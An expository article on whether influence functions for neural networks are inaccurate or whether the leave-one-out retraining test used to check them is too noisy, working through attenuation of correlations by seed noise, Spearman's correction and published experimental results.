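# Do influence functions fail in deep networks, or is the retraining test too noisy to tell?

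## The fragility claim and the retraining test behind it

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how much one training example matters to a trained model. A model's loss on an example measures how wrong its prediction is, and training adjusts numbers called parameters to make the average loss small. Given a finished model, an influence function uses derivatives to estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Statisticians worked on the method in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with small datasets, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. It is now one of a wider family of methods, called training data attribution, that score training examples by their effect on a model's output. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled data,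 debug models, and trace a language model's output to the text it learned from.

An influence function estimates how the loss would change if a training example were deleted and the network trained again. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but doing it for a few examples provides a check on the estimates. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran this check on networks of increasing size. They found that predicted and actual changes often agreed poorly, and concluded that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. But a low correlation alone doesn't show whether the predictions or the retraining results are at fault.

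### The formula

Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on an example $z$. Training on $n$ examples means minimising the average loss

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta),$$

which yields the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. Every example enters the average with weight $1/n$. Suppose one example $z$ now gets some extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. With $\epsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's own term, and only the other $n-1$ examples remain. (The sum still has $n$ rather than $n-1$ underneath it, but that rescales the loss without moving its minimum.) So removing an example is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$. The change is small and shrinks as datasets grow. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, put it at about 0.0066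 for Iris, a classic dataset of 150 flowers, and about 0.000016 for MNIST, a much larger set of handwritten digits.

Influence functions treat this small change as if it were infinitesimal. The estimated change in the loss on a test example when $z$ disappears is

$$\Delta L_{\text{test}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the removed example $z$, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest. Training on $z$ kept the parameters from moving in that direction, so they shift that way when $z$ is removed. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse,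 $H^{-1}$, converts the gradient into a parameter shift that is larger in directions where the loss is flatter. The gradient at the test example then converts this shift into a change in test loss, and $1/n$ sets the scale.

The gradient of $R$ is zero at a minimum, so removing $z$ leaves a gradient of $-\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ at $\hat\theta$. Moving the parameters by a small $\Delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\Delta$. The new minimum therefore lies where $H\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, and the chain rule converts $\Delta$ into a change in test loss. A positive result means the test loss rises without $z$, so $z$ was helping. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that Koh and Liang wrote their version for added weight, which flips the sign.

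All of this assumes that $\hat\theta$ is a minimum and that the loss has upward curvature in every direction around it. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both conditions, because people rarely train them to convergence and their loss has flat and downward-curving directions. In that case, $H$ may have no inverse or a misleading one. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $H$ so that the inverse exists. The user has to choose $\lambda$, and there may be no reference value to tune it against. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, add that the computation can diverge when $\lambda$ is too small.

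Large networks require a further approximation because their Hessians are too large to write out. For a network with 25 million parameters, the Hessian has more than 600 trillion entries. Koh and Liang used an iterative procedure to approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient once per test example, then multiplied the result with the gradient of each training example.

### The retraining test

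The standard check of these estimates goes as follows.

1. Train a network on all $n$ examples and store its parameters.
2. Pick a test example and record the network's loss on it.
3. Compute the influence estimate of every training example on that test example.
4. Choose some training examples, usually those with the largest estimates. For each one, delete it from the full training set, train again, and record how far the test loss has moved.
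5. Correlate the predicted changes with the measured ones.

The fourth step is leave-one-out retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd define the leave-one-out influence of $z$ as the test loss of a model trained without $z$ minus the test loss of a model trained on the full training set. Measuring it for all $n$ training examples takes $n+1$ training runs, so published tests usually cover no more than a few dozen examples.

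Researchers compare influence estimates with retraining results using Pearson or Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so adding a constant to one column or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change it. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on how the two columns order the examples. One or two examples with very large effects can produce a high Pearson value even when the order of the rest is close to random. Basu and colleagues reported both but considered Spearman often the better choice, because people mostly use influence estimates to find which examples matter most.

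Training a network also involves random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different networks, with somewhat different losses on any given test example. *f-INE* (2025) shows these differences in test loss, and also shows that influence scores are inconsistent when the data order changes.

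Retraining without the deleted example can start from scratch or from the stored parameters. Cold-start retraining begins again from initial weights, while warm-start retraining continues from the stored parameters for a limited number of steps. Warm-start retraining takes much less computation and is closer to what the formula describes, which is a small displacement around $\hat\theta$. For a strictly convex loss, one with a single minimum, both procedures end in the same place. A neural network has many minima, and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains that the one it reaches can depend on where training started.

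### Koh and Liang's results

Koh and Liang ran the test first on a model that satisfies the assumptions. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier with a convex loss, on 55,000 MNIST digits, took a test digit that the model got wrong, and removed, one at a time, the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence. Predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Predictions from a faster, stochastic approximation of the inverse Hessian were nearly as accurate.

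Their neural network was very small even for 2017, because they had to retrain it many times. It was a convolutional network (CNN, a type of network for images) with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000, each over the full training set, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they used damping of 0.01. They then deleted each of the 100 most influential examples in turn, retraining from the stored parameters for 30,000 steps each time. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

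Because the network had not converged, it would keep learning during retraining whichever example was removed. This could undermine the result, but Koh and Liang argued that the extra learning moves the parameters by roughly the same amount for every deleted example, and a shift common to all the measurements does not affect a correlation. Their argument holds as long as the shift is the same for every example.

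### Basu, Pope and Feizi's experiments

Basu and colleagues observed that this small network was one of very few deep networks on which anyone had shown influence estimation to work. They wanted to learn how widely it worked, and started with networks small enough that they could compute and invert the Hessian exactly.

These first networks classified the 150 flowers in the Iris dataset. Training used full-batch gradient descent, with the whole training set in every step, for 60,000 steps. Retraining ran for 7,500 steps from the optimum. The test example was the one with the highest loss, and the comparison covered the top 16.6% of training points, or at most 25 points.

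For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the parameters) and 0.508 without it. The Hessian had no inverse without weight decay, so the authors added damping of 0.001, and the estimator therefore changed along with the network. To see where the error came from, they compared the size of the parameter change predicted by the formula with the size of the change produced by retraining. The two differed much more without weight decay, which suggests that the first-order approximation was failing.

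The correlation was lower in larger networks, falling from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width of a layer grew from 8 units to 50. It also fell considerably by the time the network was eight layers deep, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (a measure of the steepest curvature) kept rising. Basu and colleagues thought the rising curvature partly explained the drop, since a local approximation becomes inaccurate sooner on a sharply curved surface. Stronger weight decay lowered the curvature and raised the correlation, in one case from 0.47 to 0.72 when weight decay increased from 0.03 to 0.075.

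Retraining in the Iris experiments involves little randomness. Full-batch descent doesn't shuffle the data, and warm starts give every retrained network the same initial weights. Random seeds in the retraining step therefore seem unlikely to explain the fall to 0.508. The fall may still reflect chance in the original training. Epifano and colleagues repeated the experiment fifty times and found no significant effect of width or depth.

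The next experiment used a CNN of about 2,600 parameters trained on a tenth of MNIST, a setting close to Koh and Liang's. With weight decay, the correlations over the 100 most influential training points were good, in line with the 2017 result. They were much lower for 100 points around the 30th percentile of the influence scores. This is weaker evidence against influence functions than it seems, because those points have small estimated effects that differ little from one another, so a slight error in either the estimated or the retrained effects can scramble their order. Over the most influential training points, the Spearman correlation also varied with the test digit, from 0.92 down to 0.38. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for every test example.

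The main results are for standard image networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, the authors used the test example with the highest loss and one with a median loss. They removed each of the 40 most influential training points in turn, each time retraining from the optimum for 6% of the original number of steps. The Spearman correlations follow, with the networks listed roughly from shallow to deep.

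| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
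| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlation falls with depth, from 0.87 for the small CNN to 0.22 for ResNet-50. The decline is milder on CIFAR-10, which Basu and colleagues attributed to the networks being less oversized for that dataset. Weight decay also helped less consistently on CIFAR-10. Three of the five networks had higher correlations without it, including ResNet-18, which scored 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

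Each figure in the table comes from 40 training points and one test example. With 40 pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.16 by chance. The gap between 0.87 and 0.22 is far too large to be explained by chance, but most of the smaller differences in the table could be.

The agreement was worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Across several test examples combined, a ResNet-18 had a Pearson correlation of 0.15 and a Spearman correlation of 0.11. In a similar check, the small CNN on MNIST had correlations of 0.91 and 0.78.

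The last experiment used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, and a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters. Each image has a weight of less than one in a million, and the researchers openly asked whether removing one could measurably change the model. They picked two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster, and selected the 50 training images with the highest influence scores for each. They then retrained from the stored parameters for two more epochs (passes through the training data), about 5% of the original training time. All the correlations were below 0.15.

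The measured changes also varied a great deal, and Basu and colleagues suspected that the original network had not fully converged. So they trained it for two more epochs without removing any images. Overall top-five accuracy rose only from 92.302% to 92.336%, but the loss fell by 0.679 on one of the two test images and rose by 0.066 on the other. They concluded that such changes can overpower the effect of deleting an image, "making the ground-truth estimates noisy". If they are right, the ImageNet figures, the worst in the paper, are weak evidence for or against influence functions.

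Koh and Liang's argument about a common shift also applies here, but only partly. If two more epochs lowered the loss on the fox image by exactly 0.679 whichever training image was removed, the correlation would not change. But if the data order differs between retrainings, the shift also differs, and this variation can easily be larger than the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* compares warm-start retraining with retraining from scratch. The parameters differed little and the correlations were similar, so the paper treats the warm start as an acceptable shortcut. It also repeats the MNIST test from several random initialisations, with the small CNN and with LeNet, and reports that the correlations were inconsistent but varied little. This repetition measures how stable the final correlation is when the whole experiment is rerun.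 Judging the noise in the retraining test would require knowing how much the measured effect of deleting one particular example changes under another seed, which the repetition does not measure.

To get a reliable ground truth at ImageNet scale, they proposed removing groups of examples, whose joint effect should be easier to detect. Their preliminary attempts on smaller datasets were not encouraging. For ResNet-18, the correlations across group sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. Removing a group is also a bigger change, so the assumption that the change is small is less likely to hold.

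### What a low correlation could mean

The simplest reading is that the influence estimate is inaccurate. The Hessian approximation may be crude, or the loss may curve too much for a first-order formula to capture the true change. Basu and colleagues leaned towards this reading for most of their results. The Iris experiments support it best, because they used the exact Hessian and retraining involved almost no randomness.

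The measurement may instead be noisy, in which case the estimate could be close to the true average effect of removing an example and still correlate poorly with any single retraining run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports this pattern in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The outputs after different deletions overlapped so heavily that the leave-one-out correlation was close to zero, but averaging over a very large number of seeds revealed a signal. (The estimator in that experiment is related to the influence function but differentiates through the training process.) Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of training runs needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

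Influence estimates and retraining results may also measure different things. The formula describes a small, damped change around one set of trained parameters, while retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum. Bae and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to differences of this kind. They found that influence functions closely match the effect of removing an example while keeping the model near its existing parameters and predictions. If they are right, more seeds and a more accurate inverse Hessian would leave most of the disagreement with retraining, and a fair test of influence functions would have to measure that effect instead.

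## How noise in retraining lowers the measured correlation

Random error in a measurement lowers its correlation with anything else. Psychologists noticed this in the early 1900s, because the same person scores differently each time they take a mental test, and derived a formula for the size of the effect. Retraining has the same problem, since deleting one example under two different seeds gives two different results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, apply the formula to training data attribution. They retrain on random halves of the data rather than deleting single examples, but the algebra is the same.

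### Signal and noise

Suppose a researcher deletes example $i$, retrains with seed $s$, and finds that the test loss has changed by $y_i(s)$. The average of $y_i(s)$ over all possible seeds is the example's expected influence, $F_i$. The rest is error:

$$y_i(s)=F_i+\varepsilon_i(s).$$

The error averages to zero over seeds because $F_i$ is the average. Each measured change is the difference in loss between a network trained with the example and one trained without it, and both losses depend on chance. But the standard test compares every retrained network with the same original network. The original's loss shifts all the measured changes equally, which does not affect the correlation, so only the retrained networks contribute noise.

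The signal variance, $\sigma_F^2$, measures how much expected influence varies across deleted examples. The noise variance, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, measures how much the result for a single example varies across seeds. The noise-to-signal ratio is $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$.

This ratio depends on the network and on which examples the researcher deletes. If the deletions all have similar effects, $\sigma_F^2$ is small and $\lambda$ is large, even when training is no more random than usual. The ratio also depends on how many examples the researcher deletes at once. Vary and colleagues measured ratios between 0.19 and 3.43 for random halves of three datasets. The ratio for single deletions should be much larger, because removing one example changes a network far less than removing half the data.

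### The attenuation formula

Write $G_i$ for the influence estimate of example $i$, and $\rho$ for the correlation between these estimates and expected influence. This is the true correlation, which the test is meant to find. The researcher retrains $R$ times for each deletion, with independent seeds, and averages the results to get $\bar y_i$. Averaging $R$ independent errors divides their variance by $R$. If the errors are also unrelated to the influence estimates, then

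$$\operatorname{Cov}(G,\bar y)=\operatorname{Cov}(G,F),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

Noise leaves the covariance unchanged but increases the variance, so the measured Pearson correlation is

$$r_R=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(G,F)}{\sigma_G\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Statisticians call this effect attenuation. Suppose the signal has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise a standard deviation of 3, so that $\lambda=9$. If the researcher retrains once per deletion, an estimator with a true correlation of 0.8 has a measured correlation of $0.8/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.25. Averaging over ten seeds per deletion raises the measured correlation to $0.8/\sqrt{1.9}$, or about 0.58, even though the estimator is the same.

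Deleting more examples reduces the chance scatter in the measured correlation, but the result still settles at 0.25 rather than 0.8. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* already warned that "no mere increase in the number of observations" can shrink this gap. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, make the same point about modern biology, where they think researchers have largely neglected it.

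The formula also gives the amount of noise needed to produce a low score. Suppose the estimates of Basu and colleagues for ResNet-50 on MNIST were as good as those for their small CNN, with a true correlation of 0.87, and noise alone lowered the score to 0.22. Then $\lambda$ would have to be $(0.87/0.22)^2-1$, or about 15, which means the noise would have nearly four times the standard deviation of the signal. This is approximate because their figures are rank correlations. Whether their retraining was that noisy would have to be measured.

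### Reliability and the highest possible score

A researcher can learn how noisy the retraining results are without computing any influence estimates. It is enough to carry out the whole set of deletions twice, with fresh seeds the second time, and correlate the two sets of results. Their errors are independent, so the only thing they share is the signal, and their covariance is $\sigma_F^2$. Each set has variance $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The expected correlation between them is therefore

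$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}=\frac{1}{1+\lambda/R}.$$

This is also the share of the measured variance that is signal, which psychologists call the reliability of a measurement. The measured correlation is the true correlation $\rho$ multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A perfect predictor of expected influence has $\rho=1$, so its measured correlation is the square root of the reliability, and no estimator of expected influence can be expected to do better.

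Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* traces this square root to work on school tests in the 1910s. The psychologist Truman Kelley wanted to know how closely marks on a forty-word spelling test would correlate with pupils' true spelling ability, which nobody can observe directly. Expected influence can't be observed directly either, because no one can average over every possible seed.

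The cap is higher than the reliability. When $\lambda=9$, two single-seed sets of retraining results have an expected correlation of only 0.10, but a perfect predictor scores 0.32 because it adds no noise of its own. Influence estimates can therefore correlate better with retraining results than two sets of those results correlate with each other, and a seemingly poor score of 0.3 may be close to the best possible.

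The table continues the example with $\lambda=9$.

| Seeds per deletion | Reliability | Score of a perfect predictor | Score of an estimator with true correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

### Spearman's correction

If noise lowers a correlation by a known factor, dividing by that factor should restore it. The psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, published this correction in 1904. Writing $r_{xy}$ for the observed correlation between two measurements, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ for their reliabilities, his estimate of the true correlation is

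$$\hat\rho=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}.$$

For a fixed set of influence estimates, only the retraining results contain noise, so the researcher divides the measured correlation by the square root of the reliability of those results. A measured correlation of 0.25 with a reliability of 0.10 becomes about 0.79.

As Traub recounts, Spearman used the correction to challenge Karl Pearson, who had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers for both physical and mental traits. Spearman raised the figure for mental ability to 0.8. Pearson replied that the formula had to be wrong because it sometimes gave correlations above 1. Spearman later attributed such values to sampling error and recommended setting them to 1.

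Pearson's complaint is a practical concern here. With 40 deletions, dividing by 0.32 turns the usual chance scatter of about 0.16 into about 0.5, so the corrected value of 0.79 could easily have come out at 0.3 or above 1. The reliability estimate is also uncertain. If the true reliability is 0.10, two repeats of 40 deletions can easily have a negative correlation, which makes the correction meaningless. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* lists cautions from a 1996 article by Paul Muchinsky, including that the correction does not replace precise measurement and that corrected correlations are unsuitable for significance tests.

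### How many seeds are enough

More precise measurement means more seeds. Spearman and William Brown, in papers that appeared side by side in 1910, gave a formula for how reliability grows when a researcher combines several measurements. If one retraining has reliability $r_1$, the average of $R$ retrainings has reliability

$$r_{(R)}=\frac{R\,r_1}{1+(R-1)\,r_1}.$$

Substituting $r_1=1/(1+\lambda)$ gives $1/(1+\lambda/R)$, as before. Solving for $R$ gives the number of seeds needed to reach a target reliability $t$:

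$$R=\frac{t\,(1-r_1)}{r_1\,(1-t)}.$$

When $r_1=0.10$, reaching a reliability of 0.5 takes 9 seeds per deletion, and reaching 0.9 takes 81. For 40 deletions, a reliability of 0.9 requires 3,240 training runs, whereas Basu and colleagues based their main results on 40 retrainings per test example. Running 3,240 retrainings is practical for a small network but not for one that takes days to train.

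Spearman (1910) thought a correlation between two things had little scientific value if it depended as much on "the mere efficiency with which they happen to have been measured" as on the things themselves. A single-seed retraining test with $\lambda=9$ has this problem because the same estimator could score anywhere from 0.25 to nearly 0.8, depending on how many retrainings the researcher ran.

### Noise in the attribution scores

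Influence estimates can be noisy too. They depend on the trained network used to compute them, and some methods add more randomness. Vary and colleagues give the examples of random projections, which compress the gradients, and random sampling during the curvature calculation. If the target is expected influence, differences between networks are also error, and researchers can reduce this error by averaging scores from several independently trained models, called an attribution ensemble.

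Let $c$ be the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores from one model, and $E$ the number of models in the ensemble. The measured correlation is then approximately

$$r_{R,E}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda/R)(1+c/E)}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between expected influence and the scores averaged over all possible models. Suppose $\lambda=9$ as before, and the scores contain as much noise as signal, so $c=1$. With one seed and one model, an estimator with $\rho=0.8$ has a measured correlation of 0.18. Averaging the scores over ten models raises this to 0.24. Using ten seeds per deletion instead raises it to 0.41, and doing both raises it to 0.55. The extra models take much less compute than the extra seeds, because the same ten models can be used for every deletion, whereas ten seeds per deletion multiply the retraining compute by ten.

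Correcting for noise in the scores also changes which estimator the researcher is judging. Someone who computes influence from a single network gets that network's noisy scores, but the corrected correlation describes an ensemble they don't have. Correcting for noise in retraining doesn't change the estimator, because that noise comes from the test.

### Expected and seed-specific influence

So far the variation between seeds has counted as error, which is right when the target is expected influence. But a researcher may instead want the seed-specific influence, meaning the effect deleting an example would have had on one particular network with its random choices held fixed. For the run with seed $s$, this is $F_i+\varepsilon_i(s)$, so $\varepsilon_i(s)$ is part of the target.

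An influence function could in principle predict the part of an example's effect that depends on the seed. Its gradients and Hessian come from one trained network, whose final weights depend partly on the seed. If an example has an unusually large effect on that network, the gradients may reflect it. A method that used only the training data could not predict this part.

The choice of target greatly affects the scores. The next table keeps $\lambda=9$ and compares two perfect estimators, one for each target. Noise here includes only what differs between deletions, since a shift common to all of them would cancel.

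| Estimator | Retraining with the same random choices | Retraining with another seed | Average over very many seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect for expected influence | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Perfect for the seed-specific influence of one run | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

An estimator that perfectly predicts influence in one training run looks almost worthless when the researcher retrains with another seed. Similarly, a perfect estimator of expected influence poorly explains an individual network.

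The right target depends on the purpose. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) argue for expected influence. This suits someone looking for mislabelled data, who wants examples that are likely to harm other models too, and someone deleting examples to remove an unwanted bias, who will train a new network afterwards. But an engineer investigating why a network already in use made a certain mistake has reason to care only about that network.

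Karthikeyan and Søgaard also conclude that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard, partly because its results barely correlated between initialisations in their experiments. The low correlation supports this conclusion only if a single retraining is supposed to measure expected influence. Seed-specific influence may really differ from run to run, and each retraining may have measured it correctly. Their own definition of leave-one-out influence is closer to the seed-specific target, because it keeps the random initialisation the same before and after the deletion.

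Fixing every random choice makes training deterministic, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that leave-one-out influence can then be computed exactly. Retraining once without an example gives its influence for that seed, while averaging over more seeds would estimate a different quantity, its average influence across seeds. If influence estimates still correlate poorly with retraining when the seed is fixed, seed noise can't explain the poor correlation.

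Basu and colleagues' experiments fall between the two cases. They used warm starts, retraining from the original network's trained weights, so only randomness during retraining could add noise. Large differences between networks trained from scratch are therefore not enough to explain the low correlations they measured.

### Assumptions and limits

The formula assumes that the errors are independent of the influence estimates. William Brown criticized Spearman's correction in 1910 for a similar assumption, arguing that measurement errors were not really random. According to Traub, Spearman answered that an investigator who finds correlated errors, for example because someone was ill during both tests, should design a better experiment. For a test of expected influence, a better design uses separate seeds for the attribution models and the retrained models. If the two share a network, their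 errors may be correlated, which adds a term to the covariance and can push the measured correlation up or down.

Averaging also works only if the errors are independent. Ten retrainings that continue from the same stored parameters share any error specific to that starting point. As more of them are averaged, the result converges on the effect of deletion for that network, which may be far from expected influence.

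Using one seed for every deletion is less of a problem than it may seem, because part of the seed's effect is the same for every training subset and cancels out of the correlation. This is the same as Koh and Liang's argument about a common shift. Vary and colleagues used one seed in one of their experiments and removed the shared part of its effect before estimating the noise. The part that differs between subsets does not cancel.

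Spearman distinguished accidental errors from regular ones and meant his correction only for accidental errors. Stopping too early in the retraining test would be a regular error, because every measured effect would be incomplete. The average over seeds would then reflect incomplete retraining, and neither more seeds nor the correction could fix that.

The derivation is for Pearson correlation, but many published scores are rank correlations. Vary and colleagues convert one to the other by assuming that the estimates and retraining results follow a joint normal distribution. Under that assumption, a Pearson correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.79. The conversion worked well in their tests on random subsets, but it may work less well for single deletions, where a few examples can have far larger effects than the rest.

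Even when all the assumptions hold, noise can't explain every low score. If the true correlation is zero, the expected score is zero at every noise level, so averaging more seeds won't raise it. If the true correlation is 0.2, a noise-free test will give 0.2. A low score is strong evidence against an estimator when retraining is reliable. With a reliability of 0.9, for example, correcting a measured correlation of 0.2 for noise raises it only to 0.21. With a reliability of 0.10 and 40 deletions, a good estimator is expected to score 0.25 and a useless one zero. Chance moves either score by about 0.16, so the test can barely distinguish them.

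## How much leave-one-out influence changes between seeds

Noise lowers the score in the retraining test more when the measured effect of a deletion changes more from seed to seed. Large changes are likely, because predictions for single images vary a lot between seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, overall test accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points. But the networks classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%, and whether a network got one right was almost unrelated to whether it got the other right.

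Errors like these mostly cancel in the overall accuracy, but leave-one-out influence usually concerns the loss on a single test example, where they don't cancel. Suppose deleting a training example lowered the chance of classifying the first image correctly by one percentage point. Distinguishing this drop from noise would take roughly 18,000 independent runs with the example and another 18,000 without it.

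### Agreement between two seeds

Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured how well leave-one-out results agree between seeds. They trained a simple CNN with weight decay on two binary classification tasks. One task used 1,000 training images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, and the other used about 800 of the letters A and B from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. Each task had 200 test images.

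They computed the leave-one-out influence of every training image on every test image under four initialisations, keeping the data order and all other settings fixed. For each test image they correlated the scores from two initialisations, then averaged over the six pairs and the test images. They did the same for influence functions, using the exact inverse Hessian, and for several methods that need less computation and multiply gradients without a Hessian. Grad-Dot multiplies the gradient of the training example by that of the test example. Grad-Cos does the same after scaling both gradients to length one. TracIn adds up such products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

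The table gives the average Pearson correlations and the overlap, which is the share of the top tenth of training images under one initialisation that are also in the top tenth under the other. Chance would give an overlap of 10%.

| Method | Correlation, MNIST | Correlation, CoMNIST | Overlap, MNIST | Overlap, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 0.008 | 19% | 12% |
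| Influence functions | 0.023 | 0.000 | 26% | 27% |
| TracIn | 0.782 | 0.791 | 56% | 63% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.782 | 0.617 | 59% | 63% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.955 | 0.963 | 55% | 35% |

Leave-one-out results from two initialisations were almost unrelated. Changing the data order instead gave correlations of 0.112 and 0.004, and changing the batch size gave 0.147 and 0.014.

Influence functions did no better, although their overlap was well above chance. One possible explanation is that images the network fits badly have large gradients, so they get large scores in every run, but the sign changes from run to run. Such images would often land in the top tenth without making the two sets of scores correlate.

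### What these correlations imply for the retraining test

These correlations estimate the reliability of a single retraining, so an estimator can score at most about 0.21 on MNIST and 0.09 on CoMNIST. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 89 seeds per deletion for MNIST and 496 for CoMNIST. Doing this for every training image would take about 89,000 training runs for MNIST and 400,000 for CoMNIST.

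These figures are rough, because they come from four seeds and the paper gives no error bars. As a check, we can use another experiment by Karthikeyan and Søgaard, who averaged the leave-one-out scores over 20 models with different initialisations and data orders, did the same with another 20, and correlated the two averages. For MNIST the correlation rose to 0.595. With a single-seed reliability of 0.043 we would expect about 0.47, so the result fits a slightly higher reliability of about 0.07, which would put the cap at 0.26 and the number of seeds needed at about 55.

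Across 50 pairs of single models on MNIST, the average correlation was 0.238. This is more than five times the earlier figure, even though these models differed in data order as well as initialisation. Taken at face value, it raises the cap to 0.49 and lowers the number of seeds needed to 13. The cap for this one small experiment could therefore be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5. Rank correlations were much lower, at 0.050 for single models and 0.130 for averages of 20. A few images with large effects probably produce most of the Pearson correlation, while the order of the rest is close to random.

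For CoMNIST, a reliability of 0.008 would imply a correlation of about 0.14 between averages of 20 models, but the measured correlation was 0.007. The true reliability is therefore probably below 0.008. If so, even 496 seeds would be too few.

The tasks explain part of the low reliability. The classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate, so their loss on most test images was already small, and hundreds of similar training images remained after each deletion. Most of the expected influences must therefore have been close to zero, which makes the noise large relative to the signal. A harder dataset with fewer near-duplicates could give higher reliability.

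These caps also don't apply to the main results of Basu and colleagues, who used warm starts and deleted only the examples with the largest estimated influence.

Noise in retraining can't explain why influence functions are unstable, since computing them doesn't involve retraining without an example. Averaging them over 20 models didn't help, as the correlation between averages was 0.005 on MNIST and −0.011 on CoMNIST. But averaging raised the correlation for TracIn from 0.811 to 0.939 on MNIST and from 0.710 to 0.944 on CoMNIST.

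Karthikeyan and Søgaard noticed that small changes in damping changed the influence scores a lot. The Hessian was probably nearly singular, which can make one model's scores so much larger than the others' that they dominate the average. If that happened, their result is better evidence about using the exact inverse Hessian with little damping than about influence functions in general.

The high correlations of the gradient products between seeds don't show that those methods are accurate. A method that counted the pixels a training image shares with the test image would give the same scores under every seed, whatever happened on retraining. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) also distinguishes stability from accuracy, for models of tabular data that learn from synthetic tasks. Influence functions scored 0.85 for stability across seeds and checkpoints, and TracIn scored 0.80, but two stable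 methods can still disagree about which training tasks mattered.

### Averaging and detecting poisoned data

One of the two remedies Karthikeyan and Søgaard proposed was to report expected influence instead of scores from a single model. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) later took up this idea, defining an expected leave-one-out score as a ground truth for attribution methods. The CoMNIST results show that 20 models may be far too few to estimate this expected score.

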